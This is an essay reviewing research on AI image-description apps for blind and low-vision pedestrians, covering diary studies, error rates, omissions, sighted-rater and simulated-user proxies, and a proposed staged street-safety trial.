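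In *Enabling Agency in Access to Visual Experiences for Blind Users*, Jain (2026) names three conditions for making one's own decisions: knowing the options, being able to choose among them, and getting clear feedback on the outcome. Jain credits SceneScout with supporting the first two. Omissions undermine the first, because users can't choose a route for its audible signals if the description leaves them out. Users would have to get the feedback by walking the route and discovering which details were wrong or missing.

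The participants also weren't typical of the people who might use these tools. SceneScout's participants were technology employees, who were probably more familiar with AI than most blind people. StreetReaderAI's participants had more varied backgrounds, but most were comfortable with technology. Only three of the 21 people in the two studies had low vision, although most people with sight loss have some sight. A person who can make out painted stripes or a brightly coloured curb might want descriptions to cover contrast and lighting, which hardly came up in either study.

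## Evidence from everyday use

Outside the laboratory, people use description tools mostly at home, so researchers have collected hundreds of questions about food packets, letters and household objects, but very few about street crossings.

The most detailed record is a diary study by Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*. Twenty blind and low-vision people used an app called VisionPal for two weeks between October and December 2024. The app worked much like Seeing AI and used GPT-4o. Users took a photograph, heard a one-sentence description and could then ask questions. They also filled in a short survey about where they were, what they had wanted to know, and how much they trusted the answer.

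The team adjusted the figures for the 551 diary entries so that heavy users would not dominate. After this adjustment, 66 percent of entries came from living spaces and 10 percent from transit settings, which included airports and the insides of cars and planes. Navigation was the stated goal in only 2.5 percent. One participant checked a crossing light, and another wanted to find the entrance to a train station.

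In *Say It My Way* (2026), Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues at the University of Maryland found a similar pattern with a commercial app. Eleven blind people used Be My AI for ten days and submitted 363 interactions. About 81 percent took place indoors and 88 percent in familiar surroundings, and in 85 percent the participant was not in a hurry.

These shares don't show that people have little need for descriptions on the street. Be My AI's terms say that it is "not designed or intended to be used as a mobility aid", and the VisionPal team told participants not to base critical decisions on the app alone. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues raise the possibility that people also avoid using an app outdoors because its answers are too long or too often wrong, but their data can't confirm or rule this out.

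### Accuracy in the diary study

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues compared VisionPal's descriptions with the photographs to check for hallucinations. About 92 percent of the descriptions contained none.

Like the grading of SceneScout's sentences, that score doesn't count omissions. The researchers limited descriptions to one sentence partly to encourage questions, so the app was bound to leave things out. One participant wrote that getting all the information felt "like pulling teeth".

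In the team's earlier diary study, which used an older captioning model, only 32 percent of descriptions got full marks for accuracy. But that study used a different standard, giving full marks to descriptions that matched how a person would describe the scene. The newer app is probably better, since average satisfaction was 4.1 out of 5 compared with 2.8 in the earlier study, but the two accuracy figures can't show how much better.

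VisionPal did much worse when participants asked questions. The table covers the 549 questions that the researchers judged answerable from the photograph.

| Result | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Correct | 56.6% |
| Partly correct, with something missing but nothing false | 6.4% |
| A mixture of true and false information | 7.8% |
| Wrong | 14.4% |
| No answer to the question | 14.8% |

Leaving out the questions that got no answer, about 26 percent of the answers contained something false (122 of 468).

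How well these results apply to streets depends on the task. Participants most often asked the app to read text, and 35 percent of the responses to those questions contained false information, such as the wrong dose of a medicine. Pedestrians have much less small print to read at a crossing. Questions about where something was are closer to what a pedestrian asks, and about 32 percent of the responses to those were at least partly wrong. There were only 21 such questions, however, so the true error rate could plausibly be between about 15 and 50 percent.

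Participants asked follow-up questions in 68 percent of entries, but they were less likely to do so in public, where they would have had to speak aloud, or when they wanted a quick idea of their surroundings. StreetReaderAI's participants asked questions freely, but they were sitting at a computer. On a busy street, people may depend more on the first description and so be less likely to discover what it omits.

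### Two blind travellers on a campus

*Check Now, Can You See It?* (Zeidieh and Seo, 2025), by two blind researchers, is the most detailed outdoor account. They tried four assistants that accept speech and live video: ChatGPT with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, and Meta's Live AI on Ray-Ban glasses. They met online weekly for six months, then spent three hours together on the University of Illinois campus in Urbana-Champaign, looking for a building, a recycling bin and a bus on a particular route.

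In one technique, they told the assistant in advance what they were looking for and asked it to look whenever they said "check now". This worked reliably if they stopped, pointed the camera towards the target and tilted it slightly upwards. It therefore worked best for someone who already had some idea of where the target was.

The assistants' descriptions were unreliable while travellers were walking. They sometimes described what had been in view moments earlier, apparently because the assistants sampled single frames instead of following the whole video. Such a description may match the frame the model received, but by the time the traveller hears it, a bus may have left or a bin may be behind them.

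The other technique was to hold a hand in front of the camera and ask what the hand was pointing at and which way to move. This sometimes helped, but the assistants also gave directions the wrong way round. One wrongly insisted that an elevator was behind some trash bins. None of the assistants helped the travellers correct their aim, although Google has since added aiming directions to Gemini Live with Guided Vision.

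Zeidieh and Seo both have a little sight, formal mobility training and long experience of travelling alone, so a beginner might find these assistants harder to use. They were also searching for things they had named in advance. Their account is therefore good evidence of late and misplaced answers, but weaker evidence about whether an assistant would mention a hazard unprompted.

Another study of live video, *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT's Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, found that ChatGPT could send people the wrong way while telling them, "You're almost there! Keep going!" It also did not retain routes they had already taken. Participants valued ChatGPT as an addition to their own mobility skills, and those skills gave them some protection against such mistakes.

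### Problems reported in surveys

In 2025, the American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 1,735 people, 1,070 of whom had disabilities. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) credits a working group of 19 disability organisations with helping to shape the questions. According to SmarterArticles' *When Help Makes Things Up* (2026), 91 disabled users of visual description tools reported mistakes that had harmed them or made their lives harder. This is a count of people, so it can't show how often a description causes harm.

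The examples that SmarterArticles quotes are about using AI tools to read text. One person asked how to use a tube of skin medicine and got instructions to chew four tablets twice a day. When a tool read tax forms for another person, it gave false information that could have led to serious filing mistakes. Both users noticed the errors in time.

Disabled users were more likely than non-disabled users to rate visual descriptions as "mostly accurate" (56.3 percent against 46.4 percent), but they were more sceptical of captions of speech. The Foundation suggests that disabled people can detect errors in captions more easily than errors in visual descriptions. This is plausible, since a deaf person can often compare a caption with the speaker's lips and gestures, whereas a blind person may have nothing to compare a description with. But disabled and non-disabled users may also use the tools for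 different things, and people who would otherwise have no description may rate one more generously.

Karamolegkou and colleagues surveyed 106 people with visual impairments through Prolific, an online service for recruiting research participants. Of these, 87 percent either used AI for visual assistance or were willing to. Respondents mentioned AI giving wrong directions, misreading signs, missing hazards, and mistaking shadows for obstacles. These reports came from open-ended answers, so they are better evidence of the range of problems than of how common each one is.

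Some respondents also said that AI tools misunderstood social and multicultural cues. The team's tests support part of this complaint. The team inspected captions from two of the better open models, Qwen2-VL and Idefics3, and found that about a third were accurate but generic, leaving out details such as the name of a symbol or the presence of non-English writing. Models also answered questions about blind people's photographs less well in other languages than in English. Qwen2-VL had the best multilingual result, but it scored 44.9 percent across 34 other languages, compared with 61.9 percent in English.

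A generic description can deprive someone of a landmark. "A building with a sign" may be true of a temple that everyone in the neighbourhood knows by name, but a blind visitor can't use that description to ask for directions.

### What users gain

Several diary participants used VisionPal for tasks that would otherwise have required another person. One confirmed that he was at the right doctor's office, and another located the entrance to a church. A third asked about signs near an airport car park so he could guide a relative to the pickup area. Map directions often end at an address, so a description that helps someone find the door can be valuable even if it doesn't help them cross the street on the way there.

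Descriptions also had benefits unrelated to navigation. A Paralympic athlete checked on her guide dog while running on a treadmill, and a man moving house found labelled boxes without opening them. People could read letters and medical papers without showing them to a friend, although VisionPal sometimes refused to read private information. In the Maryland study, one participant was delighted to learn that another plane was parked beside hers.

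Of the 363 interactions with Be My AI in the diaries, 286 (79 percent) gave participants what they wanted, by their own account, within seven rounds of conversation. The median was two rounds. In *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, Adnin and Das (2024) interviewed 19 blind users and found that they tended to trust Be My AI's descriptions more than sighted people's because the AI's were more detailed.

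Even a wrong answer can leave a user hopeful about a tool. A participant in a diary study asked an app about the buttons above his plane seat. The answer was inaccurate, but it helped him begin to understand the layout, and he said this kind of access "could be really life-changing". His enthusiasm is good evidence that he had little access before, but it doesn't establish that the app was reliable.

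### How users check descriptions

Users often detect errors by comparing a description with something they already know. When Be My AI gave "February 2024" as the expiry date on a bag of salad, one participant knew the salad couldn't be that old. Another, told that a dog bed cost $699.90, asked whether the label said $69.99. The app then gave the correct price, but Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had analyzed the picture again or just repeated his suggestion.

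To check an AI description, some people split a request into smaller questions, take more photographs or use a second app. Others check by touch or ask a sighted person. Adnin and Das identify four things that affect whether people check at all: the context, the stakes, how easy the claim is to verify, and how believable it sounds. A detailed hallucination can sound believable enough that people don't check it.

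Experience helps users judge a tool only while the tool stays the same. *Everyday Uncertainty*, by Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues, reports interviews with 20 blind screen-reader users and identifies the tools' constantly changing capabilities as another difficulty. An app that has described a street well for months may behave differently after its developer changes the model.

A review in *Biomedical Engineering Letters* concludes that major commercial visual assistive systems neither interrupt other speech to give priority to a hazard nor indicate how reliable each answer is, according to *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026). Hildebrandt (2026), in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, likewise reports that AI systems often don't signal uncertainty when they have little evidence for an answer.

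A hazard interrupt would help only if the model had detected the hazard. A reliability cue applies only to what a description includes, so it can't warn about omissions. An app could partly overcome this by reporting what it couldn't check, for example "the foot of the ramp is out of view". The cue would also have to reflect real accuracy, which is difficult when a model can give nearly the same wrong answer every time, as Lieu and colleagues found with sidewalk widths.

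### Consequences for users

The clearest physical near-miss in this evidence involved medicine rather than traffic. Outdoors, the recorded failures include wrong directions, late descriptions and false encouragement, any of which could put someone in danger near a road. The researchers did not set out to count accidents, and diary participants were told to be careful, so an absence of injuries in such a study would be weak evidence of safety.

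There is even less evidence about trips that people decide against. A VisionPal diary entry began with a photograph, so it couldn't record a journey that someone abandoned because they didn't trust the app, or one they never started because a description left out the audible signal that would have made the route usable. To find these cases, researchers would have to ask people about the trips they considered as well as the ones they made. They should also ask about trips that a description made possible, or the count would show only the harm.

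The time users lose is easier to see. In a typical diary interaction with Be My AI, the participant contributed 10 words and the app 160. At 200 words a minute, that is 48 seconds of listening, though many screen-reader users listen faster. More than half of the participants objected that they couldn't ask a question with their first photograph and had to hear a general description first. Some exchanges took much longer, and 24 ran to at least eight rounds. In *Lost in Instructions*, Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) found that household assembly and repairs could take blind users three to four times as long as sighted people. The blind users often checked one AI app against others, which someone standing at a junction doesn't have time to do.

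Many checks still end with a sighted person. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026) describes a blind woman named Laura who tried to find a stain on a blanket with ChatGPT's voice and video mode, then called a Be My Eyes volunteer when that failed. Using both services this way is reasonable, and the AI model may still reduce how often people need to call. But a user who has to confirm every important answer with a sighted person has gained less independence than one might infer from the number of AI conversations. Video calls with volunteers also require a good connection and a well-aimed camera, which a pedestrian may not have.

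Users don't check some wrong answers with another person because they see no reason to doubt them. VisionPal told one diary participant that there was no visible blue mould on a piece of cheese, and he learned otherwise only because a friend was nearby. Participants rated their trust at 3.8 out of 5 on average, although they received false information in response to more than a fifth of their answerable questions. They gave these ratings after whole interactions, many of which included an accurate description, so their trust was not entirely misplaced. Still, one participant gradually stopped cross-checking after a run of accurate answers. That may be sensible when choosing a shirt, but accurate answers indoors are a poor reason to trust the same app at a street crossing.

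### Errors that users never discover

People can report only the errors they notice, and they are less likely to notice omissions than hallucinations. If a set of street descriptions contained 20 hallucinations and 20 omissions, and users noticed half of the hallucinations but only a tenth of the omissions, their diaries would record 10 hallucinations and 2 omissions. Hallucinations would appear five times as common as omissions, even though the descriptions contained the same number of each.

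Satisfaction ratings have the same weakness. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found that low ratings often followed errors that participants noticed, such as a wrong seat number that caused confusion while boarding a plane. An answer with an error that nobody noticed could easily have received a 5. The Maryland participants' judgements of success have this problem too, since a person can be satisfied with an answer that left out something important.

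Researchers can identify some of these omissions by checking the photographs. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues have published 408 interactions, including pictures and conversations, with some material removed for privacy. Another team could calculate how often Be My AI mentioned the accessibility features and obstacles visible in the outdoor pictures. There would be few street scenes, since at most about a fifth of the diary interactions took place outdoors. The rates would also exclude anything outside the frame, such as a branch above the camera's view that the user was about to walk into.

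## Whether fixes can be trusted without testing by disabled people

Blind users can't notice every omission, so someone who can see the street has to look for the rest. Many researchers go further and rely on proxy evaluation, using sighted raters, automatic scores or simulated users to judge descriptions meant for blind and low-vision people. None of the tests of expert guidance for wheelchair routes, persona prompts or neutral wording about disability had a blind pedestrian use the result.

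How much testing by disabled people matters depends on what a developer claims. Sighted people can check whether an app now mentions more curb ramps by comparing its descriptions with photographs, but checking whether it makes crossings safer requires evidence about what happens to the blind and low-vision pedestrians who use it.

### Reasons for using proxies

Live trials can hurt people. While a sighted rater can mark down a description that reports a signal that isn't there, a blind tester at the curb might act on it and step into traffic. An and colleagues, most of them at the South Korean university KAIST, decided against collecting opinions from blind and low-vision people as they walked because of the danger and the time needed to reach varied locations.

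Interviews are safer but slow. In the KAIST study, each participant had an hour to rate about 20 descriptions. At that pace, rating each of the 2,112 descriptions in the group's later dataset twice would take 211 hours, or 35 hours for each of six participants. The team used 25 sighted raters for that dataset instead.

Sighted raters can also check a description directly against the photograph. If it mentions two lanes, they can count them, while a blind rater would have to rely on someone else's account of the picture. A developer can also retest the model on the same labelled photographs whenever it changes, but repeating a test that often would exhaust any panel of volunteers.

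Delaying a fix can also harm users, because people already use these apps outdoors. If a new prompt halves the number of invented signals without causing more omissions, holding it back for a year of trials would expose users to errors that the developer knows how to reduce.

### The KAIST preference study

In 2025, An and colleagues interviewed eight blind and low-vision people over two rounds. In the first round, an interviewer explained a scene and a request, such as entering a particular shop. Six participants then compared two descriptions, one from a small open model and one from GPT-4o mini, and rated each from 1 to 5.

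The descriptions averaged 3.87 overall, 3.65 for giving enough information and 3.11 for conciseness. Lower scores were better on the other two scales, where the descriptions averaged 1.97 for fear and 2.09 for instructions that a blind person couldn't follow.

Pairs of participants who rated the same descriptions gave matching answers only 22 to 41 percent of the time. Two who remembered being able to see liked to hear about colours, while others found them irrelevant. One wanted distances in steps and another in metres. Most participants preferred the small models to GPT-4o mini, apparently because GPT-4o mini added warnings such as "Watch out for cars or pedestrians", which they found redundant.

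In the second round, four participants each made three comparisons on each of three points. They chose a fixed format (an overview, then obstacles, then steps to take) in 8 of 12 comparisons and a human-written description over a model's in 7 of 12. Choosing at random would give 7 or more out of 12 about 39 percent of the time, so the 7 of 12 result is very weak evidence that they preferred human writing.

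These ratings also came after sighted people had removed the worst descriptions. The researchers skipped questions whose descriptions were poor or contained hallucinations, and sighted annotators reviewed the others. This was a responsible way to treat participants, but the favourable ratings therefore don't apply to the unscreened descriptions an app might produce on the street.

The team then compared the participants' ratings with automatic scores using Kendall's correlation, which measures how often the two rank a pair of descriptions in the same order. It is 1 if the order is always the same, 0 if there is no relationship and −1 if the order is always reversed.

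| Automatic score | Match with sighted ratings of ordinary captions | Match with BLV overall ratings | Match with BLV average over four aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.51 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| PAC-S | 0.56 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| BLIP-S | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Eye4B-S (KAIST) | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Every result for the overall ratings falls between about −0.13 and 0.13, and chance alone could easily produce values in that range with only 98 rated descriptions. The group built its own score, Eye4B-S, by training BLIP-S further on examples informed by the interviews. The extra training improved the match with the overall ratings by 0.002 and slightly worsened the match with the four-aspect average.

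Part of the problem is that the requests and descriptions usually ran to more than 248 tokens, which is more than these scores can properly handle. The participants also disagreed with each other, which limits how well any single score could do, since one description can't suit both a person who wants colours and a person who doesn't. Still, a developer who picked a prompt by its CLIPScore would have learned almost nothing about what these participants preferred.

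### From fear to visible safety

The same group built a larger dataset, VL-GuideData, described in the April 2026 version of Kim and colleagues' paper. Six blind and low-vision participants helped shape the criteria in the first round of interviews. The 25 sighted raters then applied a revised version to the 2,112 descriptions, and two or three people scored each description.

Kim and colleagues recognised that a sighted person can't judge how frightened a blind person would feel, and reasoned that the interviews had shown the descriptions already reduced fear. So they replaced "fear" with two checks a rater could make by looking at the picture: whether the suggested actions were safe, and whether the description was free of hallucinations. They also replaced "actionability" with the accuracy of directions and distances, and kept sufficiency, conciseness and overall quality.

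The substitution is an improvement in one respect, because a sighted rater could catch a description that wrongly reports a clear path. Such an error would make the person relying on the description less afraid while putting them in more danger.

But unlike the old check, the new ones don't measure fear. One participant said that his fear hadn't lessened because many of the instructions depended on visual clues. Fear also affects whether someone makes a trip, so a description could list every hazard accurately, pass both checks, and still persuade a capable traveller to stay at home. The evidence that fear was no longer a problem came from people sitting in an interview, listening to descriptions that others had already vetted.

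The safety check is also narrower than it sounds. Raters gave the top mark if every action in the description was safe and feasible for a blind or low-vision person. Most descriptions got that mark, although many contained wrong directions or distances. Nearly 1,000 also failed the hallucination check, which covered repetition, irrelevance and muddled order as well as invented details.

An example in the paper shows how a tidy format can hide mistakes. The user asks to enter the first building on the left, and the improved description places it at 11 o'clock, 15 to 20 metres away. The next instruction is "Turn right in the 10 o'clock direction", although 10 o'clock is to the left. The remaining instructions total no more than ten steps, which would leave most people well short of the door. Kim and colleagues present this as "a much safer and more actionable guide" than the unformatted original,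 but a blind reader could have found both problems without the photograph.

Sighted raters and BLV participants also seem to have meant different things by a good description. Sufficiency accounted for about 72 percent of the variation in the sighted raters' overall scores (a correlation of 0.85), but only 11 percent in those of the BLV participants in the earlier study (a correlation of 0.33). Removing the worst descriptions may have weakened the second correlation, and the sample was small, but the gap is a reason not to substitute one group's overall rating for the other's.

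The final product, an automatic scorer called VL-Guide-S, is even further removed from the blind and low-vision people it is meant to represent. For its specialised training, Kim and colleagues used scores that GPT-4o mini gave to about 1,570 descriptions, even though they had also used GPT-4o mini to revise descriptions for the dataset. They acknowledge that the scorer's performance on their own BLV-oriented data "remains limited".

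### Diagram descriptions and BLV teachers

A related project, *Sightation Counts* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), gives better support for using sighted raters, because blind and low-vision people judged the result. Thirty sighted people assessed AI descriptions of school science diagrams. They chose between descriptions, scored them for qualities such as accuracy, and picked the best sentence in each, but wrote nothing themselves.

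The team used these judgements to train two open VLMs, one with 2 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and one with 7 billion. For most of the preference examples, the team deleted the sentence a rater had picked as best from one copy of a text and a different sentence from another copy, then trained the model to prefer the copy that kept the best sentence. This penalises the model for omitting what sighted raters value most. For street descriptions, BLV people could choose the best sentence instead, so that the model would learn not to omit details such as a low branch.

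Eight BLV teachers at schools for visually impaired students then compared descriptions from before and after the changes. The measure is the effect size:

effect size = (average rating after − average rating before) ÷ standard deviation of the ratings

A value of 0.5 means ratings rose by half a standard deviation. In the table, "guide" means the model also received a set of questions and answers about the diagram before writing its description.

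| Quality | 2B, training | 2B, training and guide | 7B, training | 7B, training and guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succinctness | 0.06 | −0.09 | 0.37 | 1.69 |
| Diversity | 0.87 | 0.90 | −0.06 | 0.46 |
| Use as a summary | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Use for multiple-choice questions | 0.29 | −0.18 | −0.54 | 0.20 |
| Use for open questions | 1.01 | 0.76 | −0.74 | 0.00 |

Training on sighted people's judgements made the smaller model's descriptions more useful to these teachers, but made the larger model's less useful for answering questions. Adding the guide only returned the larger model's descriptions to about their original level of usefulness or slightly above. With both changes, the larger model gained an average of 0.58, but most of that came from succinctness, and the other four qualities gained an average of only 0.30.

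The paper's introduction gives an average usefulness gain of 1.67 for the smaller model, which doesn't match these results. Different teachers rated different sets of descriptions, so some of the variation between columns may come from differences between the teachers.

Kang and colleagues sensibly had sighted raters judge accuracy, which requires seeing the diagram, and BLV teachers judge usefulness. Without the teachers, the team might have assumed that training which helped one model would help the other. However, the teachers only estimated how well a description would help someone answer questions, and no students actually answered any. Unlike a diagram, traffic also keeps moving while someone rereads a description of it.

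### Criteria that leave out what blind people use

Sighted raters can apply criteria perfectly and still miss a problem if the criteria are wrong. For example, Kim and colleagues at KAIST told the sighted annotators who checked their machine-written navigation requests to reject any that relied on colour or sound, on the grounds that BLV people have trouble perceiving both.

That is wrong about sound, which Oxley and colleagues found BLV pedestrians mainly rely on when crossing roads. The annotators' guide also ruled out requests to feel the texture of a wall, although touch is one of the main ways a blind person confirms a location. Sound could reasonably be left out of a test that uses photographs, but that wasn't the reason given to the annotators.

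BLV participants later checked a sample of the requests and found most of them plausible. But they thought a BLV person was unlikely to say only "I want to cross the street", a request that had passed the sighted annotators' check. They also could not restore requests about audible signals that the rule had already excluded.

Official guidelines don't solve this problem. *ScreenAudit* (2025), which tested an AI tool for finding screen-reader errors in mobile apps, cites research showing that the standard web accessibility guidelines cover only some of the problems users encounter. The tool did better with general advice about accessibility than with the guidelines.

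Even with good criteria, a higher score may make no difference to the user. Suppose an update raises the mention rate for tactile paving at the curb from 40 to 60 percent. A cane user who would have found the paving anyway gains little. The same improvement for low branches, which a cane misses, could prevent injuries. If the update also doubled the length of descriptions, listening to them could make it harder to hear traffic.

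### Simulated users

Some developers have an AI model play the part of the user. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested how well models imitate people, including people with impaired vision. They compared answers from four 2023 models with those of 3,200 people in the United States. Some of the people answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would.

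One question asked what it is like to belong to the group in American society. For impaired vision, the researchers made 24 comparisons, using six measures of similarity for each of four models. In 18 of them, the model's answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to what people with impaired vision wrote. On political questions, this happened in 27 of 48 comparisons. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border.

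Models also gave less varied answers than people did. When the team sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. This is a serious flaw in a substitute for the KAIST participants, because their disagreements about colours, distances and detail were among the most useful findings from the interviews.

The models are old, and the impaired-vision group included colour-blind people, who experience a street very differently from blind people. Wang and colleagues expect the problem to persist in models trained to predict ordinary online text, because that text seldom identifies its author and people outside a group write much of what mentions it. They make no such claim about other training methods.

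A more recent test measured whether simulated users give the right verdict on a product. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had people in four countries ask a GPT-4o shopping assistant to change or return orders, and compared its success with what happened when GPT-4o also played the customer. They sorted the tasks into six levels by how often the simulated customer succeeded, then calculated:

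calibration error = sum over levels of (share of tasks at that level × gap between the two success rates)

The simulation's error for American participants was 15.1 percentage points, where 0 would be perfect. People succeeded 30.8 percent of the time on tasks where the simulated customer always failed, and 39.0 percent of the time on tasks where it succeeded 60 percent of the time. Chance probably explains part of the first gap, since the team chose those tasks because the simulated customer had failed all five attempts. Averaged over all levels of simulated success, the rates were fairly close, at 50 percent for simulated customers and 45.2 percent for people, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the errors.

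The simulation was also less accurate for some groups, with an error of 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Seshadri and colleagues didn't study disability or images. According to *Bridging the Interpretation Gap in Accessibility Testing* (2026), existing user simulators mostly imitate general behaviour and don't model the physical difficulty or frustration that disabled people experience with faulty interfaces.

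In an older version of this shortcut, sighted people wear blindfolds to stand in for blind people. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that such participants don't interact with the world as disabled people do. Someone who has just put on a blindfold hasn't learned to use a cane or to line up with the sound of traffic. They may value a description of the curb that an experienced blind traveller doesn't need, and be too disoriented to notice that it drowns out the sound of an approaching car.

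Simulated users are better suited to suggesting what to test. Wang and colleagues found that models could produce a wide range of answers without being assigned a demographic identity, and that randomly chosen personal details usually worked best. A developer who wants unusual questions about a street could therefore vary the destination, weather and time of day without telling the model to answer as a blind person. People would still have to decide which questions matter.

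### Who gets to choose the criteria

In *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated*, Mushkani (2026) argues that the people a test affects should be able to change it. Drawing on Mushkani's Montreal street labels, the paper proposes that test designers publish how much the labellers disagreed and how often they declined to judge, and that the designers revise disputed categories with the communities concerned.

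The Montreal labels show why revision might be needed. Under "accessibility features", labellers could choose ramps, handrails, tactile paving, elevators, wide entrances and accessible restrooms, but there was no label for audible signals. A blind participant could ask for one, and the designers would then have to visit the crossings or check city records to find out which signals make a sound.

One objection is that negotiation doesn't scale and makes results impossible to compare, since a model's score could change just because the test did. Mushkani suggests numbering each version, recording what changed and why, and reporting results by version. The labels and the prompt that lists them can change without changing the evaluation software. This seems workable, though testing on both the old and new versions for a while would add to the cost.

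Another objection is that a model judge could avoid human disagreement. Mushkani responds that the judge would apply one fixed interpretation of words such as "accessible", which affected groups would find harder to challenge. The KAIST interviews support this concern. One participant found steps more intuitive than metres, so a judge that always preferred metres would be consistent but wrong for that person. An app could let users choose between the two.

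Mushkani doesn't settle who should speak for a community or who has the final say. An organisation led by totally blind cane users might overlook the needs of people with low vision. Mushkani also proposes ways to test whether a revision worked, such as checking whether labellers agree more afterwards, but doesn't report any revision that has passed such a test.

Article 4(3) of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the General Assembly adopted in 2006, requires states that have joined it to consult disabled people closely and involve them actively, through their representative organisations, in decisions that concern them. This duty doesn't fall directly on app developers, but it would be relevant when a city buys a description tool or a regulator decides what evidence to require for one. The convention doesn't prescribe a method of testing, and a consultation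 meeting wouldn't show whether people can cross a road using the tool.

### Three separate questions

Much of the dispute over proxies comes from treating three questions as one: whether the criteria are right, whether the description is true and complete by those criteria, and whether the description helps someone who uses it.

| Study | Who chose the criteria | Who checked the facts | Who judged usefulness |
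|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Researchers, from earlier studies | Sighted researchers and annotators | Eight BLV people, in interviews and an online survey |
| Kim and colleagues | Researchers, after interviews with BLV people | 25 sighted raters | The same sighted raters, for the large dataset |
| Kang and colleagues | Researchers, from earlier studies | 30 sighted raters | Eight BLV and nine sighted teachers |

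Blind and low-vision people should have the main say on the criteria, but they may not think of everything. Someone who has never been told about wrought-iron fences or transparent bus shelters can't ask for descriptions to mention them. Mobility instructors, who teach blind people to travel, and sighted people who have studied accident records can suggest additions.

Sighted inspection is hard to replace for checking whether a description is true and complete. It works best when inspectors list what is on the street before they read the description, because fluent writing can distract them from what is missing. They should also visit some of the streets, because a photograph can cut off a branch or miss a hole behind a parked car.

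Blind testers can find some errors that sighted raters overlook, such as a right turn towards 10 o'clock, but they can't detect every omission. If a description leaves out an open cellar hatch on the left side of a sidewalk, ten blind testers might all keep to the right, arrive safely and praise the description, and an eleventh person could still fall in. A sighted inspector with a checklist would have found the omission before anyone walked there.

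Only blind and low-vision users can settle whether a description helps, because that depends on what they already learn from a cane, a dog or their hearing, and on how much attention they have left. A true and complete description can still do harm if it arrives as a quiet electric car is approaching. Tests also need to compare crossings with and without the app, because a tester who crosses safely with it might have crossed just as safely without it.

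The KAIST, SceneScout and StreetReaderAI studies leave this third question open, because no participant walked a route using the descriptions.

### What 300 safe crossings would prove

A trial on real streets would provide the missing evidence, but a small one can't establish that an app is safe. Suppose testers make 300 independent crossings and the app never makes a dangerous omission. The true rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing none in 300 crossings is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

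(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 300 = 1 percent

Someone who crosses six roads a day makes 180 crossings in a month. If the rate of dangerous omissions were 1 percent, the chance of at least one in that month would be 1 − 0.99¹⁸⁰, or 84 percent. Most such omissions wouldn't lead to an injury, because the person also has a cane, hearing and experience. To bring the limit down from 1 percent to one in 1,000, the trial would need about 3,000 crossings without a dangerous omission.

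The calculation also assumes that the crossings are independent. If ten people make 30 crossings each, they aren't, because each person tends to hold the phone the same way, walk at the same speed and choose similar routes. Statisticians adjust for this with

effective number = total crossings ÷ (1 + (crossings per person − 1) × r)

where r measures how alike one person's crossings are, from 0 to 1. Even with r at only 0.1, the 300 crossings are worth about 77 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 4 percent. If each person's crossings were all alike, there would be only ten independent results, and a rate as high as 26 percent would be compatible with a perfect record. Repeating the same few junctions causes a similar problem.

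Measuring an app's effect on actual accidents would take far longer. The collision rate in Oxley and colleagues' survey works out at roughly 1.6 percent of respondents a year. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that an app had halved this rate, a one-year trial would need about 2,900 people with the app and 2,900 without it. A small trial can measure more frequent events, such as stepping off the curb at the wrong angle, drifting out of the crossing or needing someone to intervene.

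### A staged test

A developer could combine both kinds of evidence by running the cheapest and safest tests first, and testing the app with people near traffic only after it has passed.

The developer would first pay BLV people who use different aids and have different amounts of sight, along with their organisations, to decide what a street description must include and which omissions are dangerous. Where they disagreed, as the KAIST participants did over colours, the developer would offer a setting or report the results separately. The group would also set the pass marks before anyone saw the results.

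Sighted inspectors would then label photographs of many different streets, visit a sample of those streets, and calculate mention rates, recognition rates and false alarms for each feature on the list. This stage could affordably include 3,000 examples of blocked ramps and other dangerous features without putting anyone at risk, and an app that failed it would not be tested further.

Next, BLV people would listen to the descriptions indoors and say which way they would face, whether they would expect a signal, and whether they would take the route. Comparing these decisions with the inspectors' records would reveal descriptions that are accurate but misleading. For example, "There are curb ramps at all corners" could be accurate, but a listener might line up with the middle of the junction.

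People would walk only after that, at first away from traffic and later at real crossings, with a mobility instructor close enough to stop them. Each person would use their usual aid and complete some routes with the app and similar ones without it, in random order. The instructor would record interventions and wrong turns, while a second sighted observer compared every description with the street, including hazards the tester happened to avoid. Testers would report how hard the app was to listen to, how frightened they felt and whether they would make the trip alone.

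Passing would justify a limited release, with a simple way to report errors and a statement of which places, features and kinds of user the trial had covered. Each time the developer changed the model or the prompt, the new version would be retested on the inspectors' photographs. If it mentioned any of the dangerous features less often than the old one, the developer would not release it until they had corrected it and BLV testers had repeated the walks that included those features.
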